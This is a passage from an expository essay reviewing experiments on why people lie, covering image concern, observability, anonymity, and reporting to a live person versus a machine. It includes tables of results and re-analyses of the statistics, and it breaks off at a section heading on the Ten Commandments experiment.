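That prediction requires people to count their own planned lies when they form expectations. If they consider only their honest earnings, as in Garbarino and colleagues' model, people in both groups expect to win 25 percent of the time and should behave the same way.

The table compares the effects that different theories predict on people who have lost and are able to lie:

| Explanation | Winning becomes more likely | Chances to lie become more common |
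|---|---|---|
| Direct lying cost only | No change | No change |
| Direct lying cost and image concern | More lying | Less lying |
| Loss aversion, expecting honest pay | More lying, with some exceptions | No change |
| Loss aversion, expecting to gain from planned lies | Usually more lying | More lying |
| Wish to behave as others do | Less lying | More lying |

In the group with frequent chances to lie, 162 of the 320 participants entered the winning code. About 80 should have won honestly, so about 82 lied, or 38.0 percent of the roughly 216 people who lost and saw the winning code. In the other group, 253 of the 576 participants entered it. About 144 should have won honestly, so about 109 lied, or 50.5 percent of the roughly 216 who lost and saw the code. People who had a chance to lie therefore seem to have lied less often when such chances were common, as the image model predicts.

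Feess and Kerzenmacher give a p-value of 0.0089 for this difference, but their test uses the expected numbers of winners and potential liars as if they were the actual numbers. The actual numbers depended on chance, and nobody observed them. If one group happened to contain a few more winners than expected, the test would count the extra winners as liars. Allowing for this raises the p-value to about 0.07, and the plausible range for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points less lying in the group with more chances to about 1 point more.

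This is still fairly good evidence against the version of loss aversion in which people expect to gain from their planned lies, because under that version lying should have increased. It is much weaker evidence against the version in which people expect only their honest pay, because a difference of zero is barely plausible. The gap in the urn experiment, however, is large enough to survive the same correction easily.

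Another possible explanation involves neither image nor expected pay. A loser with only an even chance of seeing the winning code may treat seeing it as a second stroke of luck and feel entitled to use it. Seeing the code would feel less like luck when almost every loser sees it. Feess and Kerzenmacher also consider whether people lied less when lying was easy because they wanted to save the researchers money. They point out that such people should also lie less when more participants win honestly, but earlier experiments found the opposite.

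If the image explanation is right, preventing some lies makes the remaining ones easier to believe, which offsets part of the reduction in lying. Suppose an employer reduces the share of results that employees can misreport from 90 to 50 percent, but can't tell which results those are. At the rates from the experiment, the share of bad results that employees misreport would fall from 34 to 25 percent. It would fall to 19 percent if the employees who could still lie did not become more willing to do so.

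### Changing what people expect others to report

The image model also predicts that people will lie less if they think many others are lying. Abeler and colleagues tested this by shifting participants' beliefs about what others would report. One group expected, on average, that 41 percent of others would report the high payment, and 55 percent of its members reported it themselves. The other group expected 62 percent, and 49 percent of its members reported it. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

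People expected many more high reports from others, but actual high reports fell slightly. This counts against a strong wish to do what others do and a strong dislike of earning less than others. Either motive should have led people to report the high payment more often when they expected others to report it.

It is much weaker evidence about image, because the change in beliefs should have affected the credibility of a high report only slightly. If high draws have a 10 percent chance and nobody lies downward, then when 41 percent of people report the high payment, the share of those reports that are honest (*ρ*<sub>high</sub>) is 10/41, or 0.24. When 62 percent report it, *ρ*<sub>high</sub> is 0.16. In either case, someone who reports the high payment is probably lying. In the urn experiment, by contrast, changing the odds raised *ρ*<sub>high</sub> from about 0.22 to 0.69.

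The urn results give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. An image weight of about £4.20 and direct lying costs spread evenly from £0 to £7 would reproduce the lying rates of 39 and 67 percent. With these values, a fall in *ρ*<sub>high</sub> from 0.24 to 0.16 should reduce high reports by about 4 percentage points. An experiment would need around 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Even a true difference of 6 points would require about 1,100 in each group, more than three times as many as in the larger urn group.

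The test also depends on participants thinking that the audience shares their new expectations. The audience in this experiment was the researchers, who might know how often people lie. A participant who changed their mind about other people's honesty, but not about what the researchers believed, would have no reason to change their own report.

A more sensitive test would start from beliefs that make a high report look credible. With the same 10 percent odds, people who expected only 15 percent of others to report the high payment would put *ρ*<sub>high</sub> at 0.67, and people who expected 40 percent would put it at 0.25. Under the values that fit the urn results, the share of high reports should differ between these groups by about 22 percentage points. An experiment with around 80 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting that difference.

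## What happens when the audience can see the truth?

Changing the odds makes a lie easier or harder to believe. If experimenters keep a record of the true outcome, nobody can believe a lie at all. *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is then 0 for any lie and 1 for any honest report, so someone who sees state *i* gains by falsely reporting *j* only if

*v<sub>j</sub>* − *v<sub>i</sub>* > *t* + *α*.

When the outcome is hidden, the right-hand side falls to *t* + *α*(*ρ<sub>i</sub>* − *ρ<sub>j</sub>*), because the audience may believe a liar and may doubt an honest person. People who care about their image should therefore lie less when the audience can see the truth.

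People who still lie when the experimenter can see the truth should claim the maximum, since a smaller lie would earn them less money without making them look honest. A record of the true outcome should make no difference to people who dislike lying but don't care how honest they look.

The ten-number task of Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel shows how large these effects might be. In Khalmetski and Sliwka's fitted model, about 35 percent of people lie when the draw is private, and most of those who lie claim a 10. When the experimenter can see the number, people lie only if a false 10 would gain them more than *t* + *α*, where *α* is 3.18. The share who lie then falls to 28 percent, and all of them claim a 10.

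### Ten boxes on a screen

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel also ran the task on a computer that kept a record. Each participant clicked on one of ten boxes, saw what was behind it and reported it. The economists used three versions because the size of a lie can be measured in more than one way.

In the version called Numbers, the boxes hid the numbers from 1 to 10, and higher reports paid more. Claiming a 10 after seeing a 2 was therefore a big lie both in money and in distance from the true number. In Words, the boxes hid words with different payments attached, so false words differed in how much they paid but not in how far they were from the truth. In Numbers Mixed, the boxes hid numbers again, but the payments did not rise with the numbers, so a lie that gained a lot of money could be close to the true number.

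| | People who lied | Liars who claimed the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction for Numbers | 28% | 100% |
| Numbers | 26% | 68% |
| Words | 33% | 91% |
| Numbers Mixed | 27% | 80% |

The model predicts the share of liars well, especially considering that its values come from a different group of participants. It predicts what they claim less accurately. Most liars did claim the maximum, but in Numbers almost a third claimed less.

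Partial lies were rarest in the Words version, where lies could differ in size only in how much money they earned. This suggests that some people dislike moving far from the true number, regardless of the payoff. The evidence is thin, because if the 390 participants in the observed game were split about equally among the versions, each version had only around 40 liars.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel found more partial lying in the private draw than in the observed game, as the image model predicts. The size of the difference is uncertain because they could only infer private lies from the overall distribution of reports. Using a fitted model, Khalmetski and Sliwka estimate that about 8 percent of all participants in the private draw told partial lies. In Numbers, 32 percent of liars did, which is also about 8 percent of all participants. The model may underestimate the private figure, since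 it also underestimated the surplus of second-best reports in Zurich.

### Raising the stakes in Berlin

Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020), in *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, repeated the Numbers version with 200 people in Berlin, who knew that the experimenter could later check their reports. Participants received the number they reported in euros. Forty-two percent lied, and 71 percent of the liars claimed a 10. Of the people who saw a 1, 93 percent overstated it, compared with 19 percent of those who saw a 9. People who saw a 9 could gain only one euro by lying, so for about a fifth of people, one euro seems to outweigh their dislike of lying and their concern about being seen to lie combined.

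Another 100 people played for five times as much, up to €50. About 40 percent overstated their number, almost the same share as before, and only 55 percent of those people claimed the maximum. The fall in maximal lies was not statistically significant. If people's reluctance to lie were equivalent to a fixed amount of money, as in the fitted model, multiplying the payments by five would raise the share who lie from 28 to about 81 percent. Their reluctance instead seems to grow roughly in proportion to the prize.

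In a third version, with the original stakes, each participant's report also set the pay of a second person, who received 11 euros minus the number reported. The second person did not know this rule, so participants had no reason to worry about looking dishonest to them. About 42 percent of participants lied again, but their lies were different:

| Share of all participants | Nobody else loses | Another participant loses |
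|---|---|---|
| Maximal lies | 30% | 14% |
| Partial lies | 11% | 22.5% |
| Downward lies | 1% | 5% |

The experimenter could identify every lie in both versions, so fear of being thought to have lied cannot explain the shift towards partial lies. Participants may have felt worse about taking more from another person, or wanted a more equal split. When the stakes were five times as large, they lied about as much whether or not another person lost money.

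### Why would anyone tell a partial lie that the audience can see through?

Abeler and colleagues compared hidden and recorded outcomes, with 155 people in one condition and 133 in the other. Both conditions had ten equally likely outcomes. Participants drew a chip by hand when the outcome was hidden, and a computer made the draw when it was recorded. Participants took their payment in coins from an envelope, so that nobody could link a report to a person.

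Reports were significantly lower when the computer had recorded the truth, and nobody in that condition underreported. A concern for social image predicts both results. But about 40 percent of the liars told partial lies, and the simplest version of the model predicts none.

That version has a fixed direct lying cost and a fixed penalty for being known to have lied. Neither grows with the size of the lie, so anyone who lies does best by claiming the maximum. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, in which people fear being thought to have taken a lot, also predicts all-or-nothing behaviour. If each visibly stolen pound causes *θ* pounds' worth of shame, people take as much as they can when *θ* is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1.

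Gneezy and Kajackaite attribute the remaining partial lies to damage to self-image, which they say grows with the size of the lie. If the damage grows at an increasing rate, some people will report less than the maximum even though a smaller lie fools nobody.

The most straightforward explanation is that people are privately more averse to larger lies, but an audience could produce the same behavior if it judged large lies much more harshly than small ones. Some liars may also not have thought about the record when reporting, or may have expected nobody to check it. These liars would still have expected a smaller claim to look more believable.

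Image may therefore still matter despite the remaining partial lies. But those lies weaken the case for using partial lies to measure image concern, because some of the surplus of second-best reports in ordinary die-roll experiments would probably exist without it.

### A number that exists only in someone's head

Participants who roll a die in private may still wonder whether someone can see it. In *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy used a mind game in which watching the die could not expose a lie. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 6, rolled a die and said whether the two matched. In the comparison group, participants rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a 5.

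Both games give an honest person a one-in-six chance of winning. There were 75 students at the University of California San Diego for each game and prize:

| Share who claimed to have won | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private die roll | 25% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Mind game | 32% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| If everyone were honest | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

At $50, these figures imply that about 8 percent of people who lost lied in the die game, compared with about 39 percent in the mind game. At every prize, more people claimed to have won in the mind game than in the die game, but the difference was statistically significant only at $5 and $50.

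Claims in the mind game generally rose with the size of the prize, while those in the die game showed no reliable trend. From the smallest to the largest prize, claims rose by 17 percentage points in the mind game and fell by 2 in the die game. That 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the contrast is rather uncertain in these two groups alone.

Two further versions of the games make the gap between them clearer. In one, participants did 15 minutes of unpaid typing before the die game, to test whether resentment would give them an excuse to cheat. In the other, another participant lost the prize if the player of the mind game claimed it. Neither change had a clear effect overall. When the two versions of each game are combined, the gap is about 21 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

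Kajackaite and Gneezy take this as evidence that people respond to larger prizes, but that in the die game fear of exposure grows even faster than the prize. They suggest that lying for $50 may look almost criminal, or that participants may think the sum is large enough for the researchers to try to detect liars.

This differs slightly from the image concern in the earlier models. If participants are certain that the die roll is private, the audience in both games sees only a claim to have won at odds of one in six, so its belief should depend only on how many people lie. The image model therefore predicts no difference between the games unless some people doubt that the roll is private.

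Suppose a participant thinks there is a chance *e* that the experimenter will find out the truth. The expected image cost of a lie is then

*α*(1 − (1 − *e*)*ρ<sub>j</sub>*).

If *α* is $10 and *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is 0.5, a 20 percent chance of exposure raises this cost from $5 to $6. The extra dollar could explain why people lie less in the die game, but it could explain why they ignore the size of the prize only if *e* or *α* increases with the prize.

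Fear of exposure does not easily explain why people report honestly by telephone. In one experiment, Germans tossed a coin at home and reported the result by telephone, and they cheated very little. Kajackaite and Gneezy regard this as an open puzzle. The sample was representative of the German population, so the low rate of cheating may have more to do with the participants than with the task.

The mind game may also make it easier for people to deceive themselves. A person who half remembers thinking of a 3 can decide it was a 4, but it is harder to misremember a die lying on the table. Kajackaite and Gneezy accept that this could increase lying but say it cannot explain the effect of the prize. That seems too strong, since a larger prize also gives people more reason to misremember.

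Other details of a mind game can also affect how much people cheat. *Cheating in Mind Games* compares two versions that differ only in the order of the steps. The order had a significant effect on cheating, even though nobody could enforce it or see cheating in either version. A difference in cheating between a mind game and a die roll may therefore reflect more than the fear of exposure.

The San Diego experiment did not include a recorded outcome. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) does, and compares draws that the experimenter could observe with a mind game, both online. Observability had such a strong effect that it could hide the effects of other changes. Researchers who record every draw may therefore wrongly conclude that the other factors they varied don't affect lying.

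### What else does a record change?

A liar may worry that the experimenter will use the record to refuse payment or stop inviting them to experiments, so *δL* might not be zero. The envelope of coins in Abeler and colleagues' experiment makes this less likely, because nobody could punish a liar they could not identify. If participants trusted the procedure, they lied less because they minded someone seeing that an unnamed person had lied, but otherwise they may still have feared punishment.

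The method of drawing is a more difficult problem. Someone who dislikes the first chip they draw by hand can put it back, draw again and report the better result, perhaps without feeling that this is lying. A single draw on a computer prevents this, so reports might fall even if nobody cares that the draw is recorded.

Redrawing cannot account for most lies. In the urn experiment where 10 percent of the chips were worth £10, 45 percent of people reported £10. Only 19 percent would have done so if everyone had reported the better of two draws, and 27 percent if everyone had reported the best of three. But redrawing could still explain part of the difference between a hand draw and a computer draw. A cleaner experiment would use the same computer draw in both conditions and change only whether the experimenter can see the result. *Observability and lying* (Fries, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021)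 also found less cheating when the draw was more observable.

The measured effect of being observed is probably too small, because participants' mistakes about whether they are observed make the two groups behave more alike. Some people in the private condition may hold back from lying because they think the experimenter can find out, as the San Diego results suggest. Some in the observed condition may overlook the record and lie as if nobody could check.

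### Which models survive?

Abeler and colleagues tested eleven models by recording the draw, changing the odds, changing beliefs about what other people report, and checking whether anyone lied downward. These four tests left only two models. Both combine an aversion to lying itself with a second motive, which is the fear of being thought to have lied in one model and the fear of being thought to lie easily in the other.

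The table gives the predictions of four explanations for three of the tests:

| Explanation | A high outcome becomes more likely | People expect more high reports from others | The audience can see the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lying cost only | No change | No change | No change |
| Lying feels less bad when others lie | Less lying | More lying | No change |
| Direct lying cost and loss aversion (expecting honest pay) | More lying | No change | No change |
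| Direct lying cost and fear of being thought to have lied | More lying | More or less lying | Less lying |
| What people did | More lying | No significant change | Less lying |

Much of the evidence against competing models comes from recording the draw. Models in which people care only about money, lying, disappointment or what others do include no audience, so they predict that a record will make no difference. Combining two of these motives does not change that prediction. Abeler and colleagues also considered models that combine a direct lying cost with a dislike of inequality or a wish to lie no more than others do, and the evidence ruled these out too.

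A lot therefore depends on a comparison that changed both the method of drawing and what the audience could see. If redrawing caused the whole difference, the comparison would no longer rule out loss aversion. Other evidence would still count against loss aversion, such as the finding that people did not lie more when they had a chance of receiving a larger fixed payment.

The test of beliefs was also easier for the surviving models to pass, because they were compatible with any result. Someone who expects more high reports may conclude that there are more liars, which makes a high report look worse. But if some people with high outcomes report lower ones to look honest, that person may instead conclude that fewer people are doing this, which makes a high report look better.

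The exercise also does not support the simplest version of either model. Abeler and colleagues let the direct lying cost take almost any form, as long as it is zero for telling the truth. A cost that grows with the size of the lie can explain why some people told partial lies when the truth was on record. Their calibrated example cannot explain those partial lies, because it uses a fixed cost of 3.

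The four tests also do not establish what *α* represents. The equations would be the same if people did not care what the audience thinks but feared a penalty proportional to its suspicion. Only the envelope of coins is evidence against this interpretation.

Perhaps few people have both motives. Abeler and colleagues treat a population in which some people are motivated only by a dislike of lying and others only by concern for their image as a special case of the combined model. The tests assess whether a model can explain all the results, so a motive that fails them, such as the wish not to look greedy, may still affect some people.

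## Does it matter who is watching, or whether they know your name?

Researchers often use "observability" to describe several ways of making people feel watched, but these affect the image cost differently. The tourist with the worn brake pads could ask a second garage to check them, which would expose a lie. The tourist could also find out which mechanic inspected the car, so that any suspicion falls on a particular person, or hear the verdict from the mechanic in the workshop instead of reading it on an invoice.

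A second inspection changes *ρ<sub>j</sub>*, which falls to 0 for a lie. A name or a conversation gives the customer no new information about the brakes, so if the two people will never meet again, it can affect honesty only through the image weight *α*. People may not mind a suspicion that nobody can connect to them, and may mind it more when the suspicious person is standing in front of them.

Fries and colleagues found that participants cheated less when the draw was more observable. They also varied how anonymous the reports were, but greater anonymity did not change the average report. This is some evidence against the image explanation. If people are honest because they care what the experimenter thinks of them, they should lie more when the experimenter can't tell who reported what.

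### Sealed envelopes in Zurich

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had already found the same thing with a double-blind version of the die-roll task. Each participant picked an envelope from a box, with five one-franc coins and a second, empty envelope inside. After rolling the die, participants kept the coins they said they had earned and sealed the rest in the empty envelope. One group of 140 left the sealed envelopes on their desks, where the experimenter could match each envelope to a participant. The other group of 137 dropped theirs into a box by the door.

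To make the procedure convincing, the researchers had participants choose their own envelopes and return the coins in a different one, so participants had no reason to suspect hidden marks. Nobody could hear how many coins they had taken.

| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope left on the desk | 5.7% | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 28.6% | 29.3% | 3.42 |
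| Envelope dropped in the box | 6.6% | 8.8% | 10.2% | 17.5% | 24.1% | 32.8% | 3.42 |

The averages are almost identical. The anonymous group claimed slightly more 5s and fewer 4s, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.97). This comparison doesn't support Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's statement in their introduction that lying increased under the double-blind procedure.

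Khalmetski and Sliwka's fitted model of the Zurich baseline gives an idea of how large an effect to expect. The table shows the model's equilibrium when *α* falls and the direct lying costs stay the same:

| Image weight *α* (francs) | Average claim | Share who claim a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.65 (the best fit) | 3.50 | 36% |
| 1.83 (half as large) | 3.88 | 50% |
| 0 | 4.36 | 70% |

The difference between the two real averages has a margin of error of about 0.36 francs. If the box by the door had removed the image concern, the average should have risen by 0.86 francs, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected the increase. If the box had only halved *α*, the expected increase would have been 0.38 francs, which the experiment had about an even chance of detecting. The result is strong evidence that anonymity does not eliminate a concern of the size the model estimates, but it doesn't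 rule out a smaller effect.

### The same average from different lies

Anonymity could also change how people lie without changing how much they claim on average. In *The effect of communication channels on dishonest behavior*, Conrads and Lotz (2015) had 246 students at the University of Duisburg-Essen toss a coin four times in private. Each reported tail paid one euro. Some students reported to a research assistant who knocked on their laboratory cabin door. Others reported to the assistant by telephone from the cabin, or used a web form in the cabin or at home.

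| Tails reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face (60 people) | 2% | 2% | 30% | 55% | 12% |
| Telephone in the laboratory (60) | 2% | 7% | 22% | 55% | 15% |
| Web form in the laboratory (60) | 0% | 12% | 23% | 47% | 18% |
| Web form at home (66) | 0% | 8% | 24% | 42% | 26% |
| If everyone were honest | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

As the channel became more distant, more people claimed the maximum and fewer claimed three tails. The first trend is statistically significant, but the second is borderline (p = 0.051) even on a one-sided test, which detects only a change in the expected direction. The average claim was between 2.7 and 2.9 tails in every channel.

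Lies became smaller here but not rarer, although a stronger image concern should have both effects. In every channel, about two-thirds of people claimed three or four tails, compared with the 31 percent expected by chance. Students facing the assistant seem to have been just as willing to lie, but less willing to tell an implausible lie.

It isn't clear that anonymity caused the increase in maximal claims. The students at home gave their bank details to receive the money, so they were hardly anonymous. Unlike the face-to-face group, they had nobody in front of them. That was the main difference, but they may also have been more distracted, and Conrads and Lotz could not assign people to the channels fully at random. The increase came mostly from women. Between the two groups that used a web form, only women were more likely to claim four tails at home.

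Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on averages. Fries and colleagues found that anonymity left average reports unchanged, but some people may have replaced partial lies with maximal ones while others became more honest. The small changes in the Zurich envelopes, with fewer 4s and more 5s, are also consistent with a shift from partial to maximal lies.

### Standing up in front of someone who knows

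The audience in these experiments could only suspect a lie. In *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, van de Ven and Villeval (2015) tested whether it matters if an observer who can see a lie also knows who told it.

Their laboratory game in Lyon had a sender, an observer and a receiver. The sender told the receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose one. Only the sender and the observer knew the payoffs:

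| | Sender | Observer | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option that favors the sender | €15 | €7 | €4 |
| Option that favors the receiver | €5 | €6 | €15 |

The observer saw the message, so they could always tell if the sender lied. In the basic version, the observer did not know which person in the room had sent it, and 45 percent of the 31 senders lied. In another version, 36 senders stood up one at a time before choosing a message, so that their observers could identify them. These senders did not lie significantly less than those in the basic version.

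Since *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is 0 for a lie in both versions, the versions differ only in whether the observer can identify the liar. But with so few senders, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. Some senders may also have told the truth because they expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they said.

To make that trick less useful, van de Ven and Villeval ran two further versions with ten options, only one of which paid the sender €15. All of these senders stood up. Among those who expected a lie to pay, 83 percent lied when the observer shared in the gain. The rate was no lower when a successful lie cost the observer €8. This shows that many people will lie in front of someone who can identify them. But there was no anonymous group with ten options, so we can't tell whether identification had an effect.

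The observers may not have been a very disapproving audience. In one version of the two-option game, sender and observer could chat for three minutes before the sender chose a message. They often discussed whether the receiver would believe the message, but hardly ever whether lying was wrong. Being known as a liar is less embarrassing when the observer is an accomplice. Van de Ven and Villeval also suggest that senders may have felt justified in lying, because honesty would have left them with only a third of what the receiver got.

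### What does a victim add?

In the Lyon game, a lie could cost the receiver €11, which introduces guilt and blame as well as image.

Suppose the receiver did know the possible payoffs and, after hearing the message, thought she had a 60 percent chance of getting €15 and a 40 percent chance of getting €4. She would expect €10.60 on average, so a lie that left her with €4 would leave her €6.60 worse off than she expected. A guilt-prone sender minds this disappointment even if nobody discovers the lie. A sender who fears blame minds only if the receiver realizes that someone misled her on purpose. A sender with an image concern minds looking dishonest to anyone, including an observer who lost nothing.

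Hiding the sender's name prevents the receiver from blaming a particular person, but the sender can still feel guilty. If people lie less when a victim can identify them, they may do so because they fear blame, even if they don't care whether anyone else thinks they are honest.

The real receivers in Lyon never learned the payoffs, so they had little reason to feel cheated. Van de Ven and Villeval cite an experiment by Greenberg and colleagues (2014) in which people lied less when the receiver would find out whether they had lied. In one version of the Lyon experiment, the observer could pay €1 to expose a lie to the receiver. Lying was about 13 percentage points more common in this version, though the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was greatest among senders who expected the receiver to ignore their message. Van de Ven and Villeval speculate that these senders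 lied in order to pass the decision on to the observer.

Adding a victim who cannot identify the liar seems to have a limited effect on how much people claim. In one version of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment in Zurich, whatever a participant did not claim of five francs went to another participant. The average claim was 3.18 francs among the 78 people who played this version and 3.46 among the 80 who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

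### A person, a robot or a web form

Having someone present at the moment of reporting seems to matter, even when everyone is equally identifiable. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and paid them two francs for each success they reported. The experimenters knew every student's name, email address and Skype name, and varied how the students reported their results.

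Some participants called an experimenter on Skype without video. Others typed their results to an experimenter in a chat, called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices, or filled in a web form. If half of the tosses were successes and people reported a share *p* as successes, they misreported a share 2*p* − 1 of the failed tosses.

| Reporting channel | Live person | People | Tosses reported as successes | Failed tosses misreported |
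|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Yes | 152 | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat | Yes | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated voice line | No | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Web form | No | 161 | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People were much more honest with a live person, but whether they spoke or typed made little difference. The most useful comparison is between the voice call and the automated line, which differed only in whether a live person was on the other end. People were less honest with the automated line's recorded human voice. The researchers ran the voice call and the web form twice, a year apart, and got almost the same results.

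The kind of lie people told also fits a concern for their image. By chance, 5.5 percent of people should toss eight or more successes. When reporting to a live person, 8.4 percent claimed that many, and when reporting to a machine, 20.9 percent did. Claims of six or seven successes, which are much easier to believe, were about equally common in both cases.

These figures give a rough idea of how much *α* must have changed. If everyone who really tossed eight or more successes said so, about 65 percent of such claims were honest when people reported to a person, but only 26 percent when they reported to a machine. The audience had about twice as much reason to doubt a high claim made to a machine, yet more people made one. If the direct lying cost was the same, *α* must have been less than half as large when people reported to a machine. The estimate is imprecise because few people made high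 claims to a person.

The basic image model doesn't predict this, because an experimenter was involved in every version, if only to pay people, and could later become suspicious of a high claim. Explaining it requires the added assumption that people care more about someone's opinion of them when that person is there as they make the claim.

Maréchal and colleagues asked 156 people online to imagine taking part in the voice call and the automated version. Respondents said they would be much more concerned about the experimenter's opinion if they reported to a person. They also expected participants to report 5.9 successes to a person and 7.3 to the automated line. The true averages were about 5.4 and 6.0, so respondents correctly predicted the direction of the effect but overestimated its size.

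Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation. The students knew that nobody would ask follow-up questions, and more cautious students were not significantly more honest or more affected by having a live person on the line. Students also felt equally little time pressure when reporting to people and machines. Some may have dreaded a cough or an awkward pause from the experimenter, which Maréchal and colleagues argue is a form of image concern. This concern is rather short-lived, though, and may depend more on the discomfort of the moment than on what the experimenter believes afterwards.

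The students in Duisburg-Essen, by contrast, misreported roughly 40 percent of their failed tosses in every channel, including the telephone. That experiment was fairly small, and the comparison between the face-to-face and home groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The gap between the voice call and the web form in Zurich was 16 points, so Conrads and Lotz could have missed an effect nearly as large.

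In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues tested whether people who want to lie avoid human contact. They had 380 new students toss a coin ten times and report the results on a web form. The students then tossed it another ten times and chose whether to report those results on a form or by calling the experimenter. Half chose the form. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it for each extra success they had claimed the first time. Luck in the first ten tosses gives nobody a reason to avoid a person the second time, so this pattern probably came from students who had lied. Those who chose the form knew that they would still have a short call with the experimenter first, so they were apparently avoiding having to lie to a person rather than having to talk to one.

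### Online meetings and machine auditors

Moving an experiment online can change who is present, what they can see and whether they know the participant's name, all at once. *Tracing the lines of deceit* (Leisge, Heggenberger and colleagues, 2025) compared 75 students in online classes with 62 in a seminar room. The students traced narrow tracks on paper, counted their own errors and announced their scores to the group. They did not expect anyone to check their drawings, but two trained raters later did.

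Leisge and colleagues found that men in online classes hid an average of 2.1 errors that would have reduced their score to zero, compared with 0.3 in person. Women hid an average of 0.8 online and 0.2 in person, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers counted all hidden errors, including those that didn't affect the score, they found no overall difference between online and in-person classes.

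This comparison is weak evidence about anonymity, because the online students had their cameras on and the experimenter addressed them by name. The cameras showed their faces but not their drawings, whereas people in the seminar room could look at a neighbor's paper. The students also knew one another and repeated the task over four weeks, so some may have been protecting their reputation for later sessions. One group took part in 2021 and the other in 2023.

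Leisge and colleagues describe the earlier research as mixed. Kroher and Wolbring (2015) found more cheating online in a die-roll task. Waeber (2021) found no overall difference, but men lied more online. Dickinson and McEvoy (2021) found more cheating among online participants who were completely anonymous, which is some evidence that anonymity matters.

Some machines may discourage cheating more than the recorded voice in Zurich did. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of what was happening than when they were alone. They also cite Biener and Waeber (2024), who found that people were more honest with a person than with a chatbot. A machine that seems aware may therefore discourage cheating, but less than a person would.

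Protte and Mir Djawadi added an auditor, either a person or a machine, to the die-roll task. The auditor might check a report, and anyone caught lying paid a large fine. When participants knew exactly how the check worked, they cheated about as much with either auditor. When the rules were vague, they cheated more with the machine. They told fewer partial lies and more often either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

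That is what one might expect if people tell partial lies to look better to another person. But participants also cheated more with the machine auditor when its rules were vague than when they were clear, and image can't explain this difference because the audience was a machine in both cases. People may have guessed differently about the risk of a fine, which could also explain why they treated the human and machine auditors differently under vague rules.

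### Why would anonymity make no difference?

Participants may not believe that they are anonymous. In *Would you lie about your mother's birthday?*, von Loessl, Bühren and colleagues (2024) question whether people in online experiments trust a promise that nobody is watching. They cite an experiment by Pascual-Ezama and colleagues (2020) that gives people some reason for distrust, because the researchers could see die rolls that participants thought were private. If people assume that researchers can always identify them, a double-blind procedure will have no effect.

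But the Zurich participants could see the box and seal the envelope themselves, so they didn't have to rely on a promise. Fries and colleagues' participants also cheated less when the draw was more observable, so they must have believed at least some of what they saw or heard about who could observe what. Distrust could explain the result only if people doubted the anonymity of their reports much more than the privacy of their draws.

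Another possibility is that people dislike being thought a liar even by someone who doesn't know who they are. An experimenter who opens an empty envelope from the box can still think that whoever returned it probably lied. In the image models, the audience judges each report and doesn't need to know the reporter's name. Abeler and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since people lied less when their true draws were recorded, even though nobody could connect a report to a person.

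People might instead worry about what the experimenter thinks of the whole group. This seems less plausible, because one person has little influence on the group's average. In a session of 20 people, someone who claims five francs instead of nothing raises it by only 0.25 francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also point to Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), whose participants shredded their answer sheets and took the money they claimed to have earned. That left no individual reports to judge, but the extra anonymity made little difference there either.

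Small samples are part of the answer. An experiment like the one with the Zurich envelopes would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of *α*. A real effect could also be small because participants in ordinary experiments are already close to anonymous. An experimenter who can match an envelope to a desk probably doesn't care who sat there, so a double-blind procedure may have little image concern to remove.

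Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi favor the explanation that people want to think of themselves as honest. This explains why anonymity has no effect, since people still know when they have lied. It doesn't explain why people lie less to a live experimenter than to a recording, unless talking to someone also makes them judge themselves more strictly.

Results from the students who tossed coins at home suggest that being identifiable may matter less than speaking to someone directly. The experimenters could identify all of them, but those who used the web form still misreported almost a quarter of their failed tosses. If *α* depends mainly on having to lie to someone directly, anonymity would change very little when the experimenter is already out of sight. Researchers could test this by varying anonymity and direct contact separately. Some people would report aloud to a stranger who never learns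 their name, and others would type their report into a form with their name at the top.

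## Can a person be their own audience?

Anonymity hides a lie from everyone except the person who told it. Self-image, a person's own belief about their honesty, could therefore restrain people who are sure that nobody else will know. Mazar, Amir and Ariely set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) and called it self-concept maintenance. In their account, people want the money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without changing that view.

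Partial lies seem to fit self-concept maintenance. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that people consider claiming the second-best outcome much less dishonest than claiming the best, so someone who rolled a 1 might claim a 4 with a fairly clear conscience. But other theories explain partial lies too. A more distinctive prediction of self-concept maintenance is that people will cheat less if something has just made them think about their own honesty.

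### The Ten Commandments experiment

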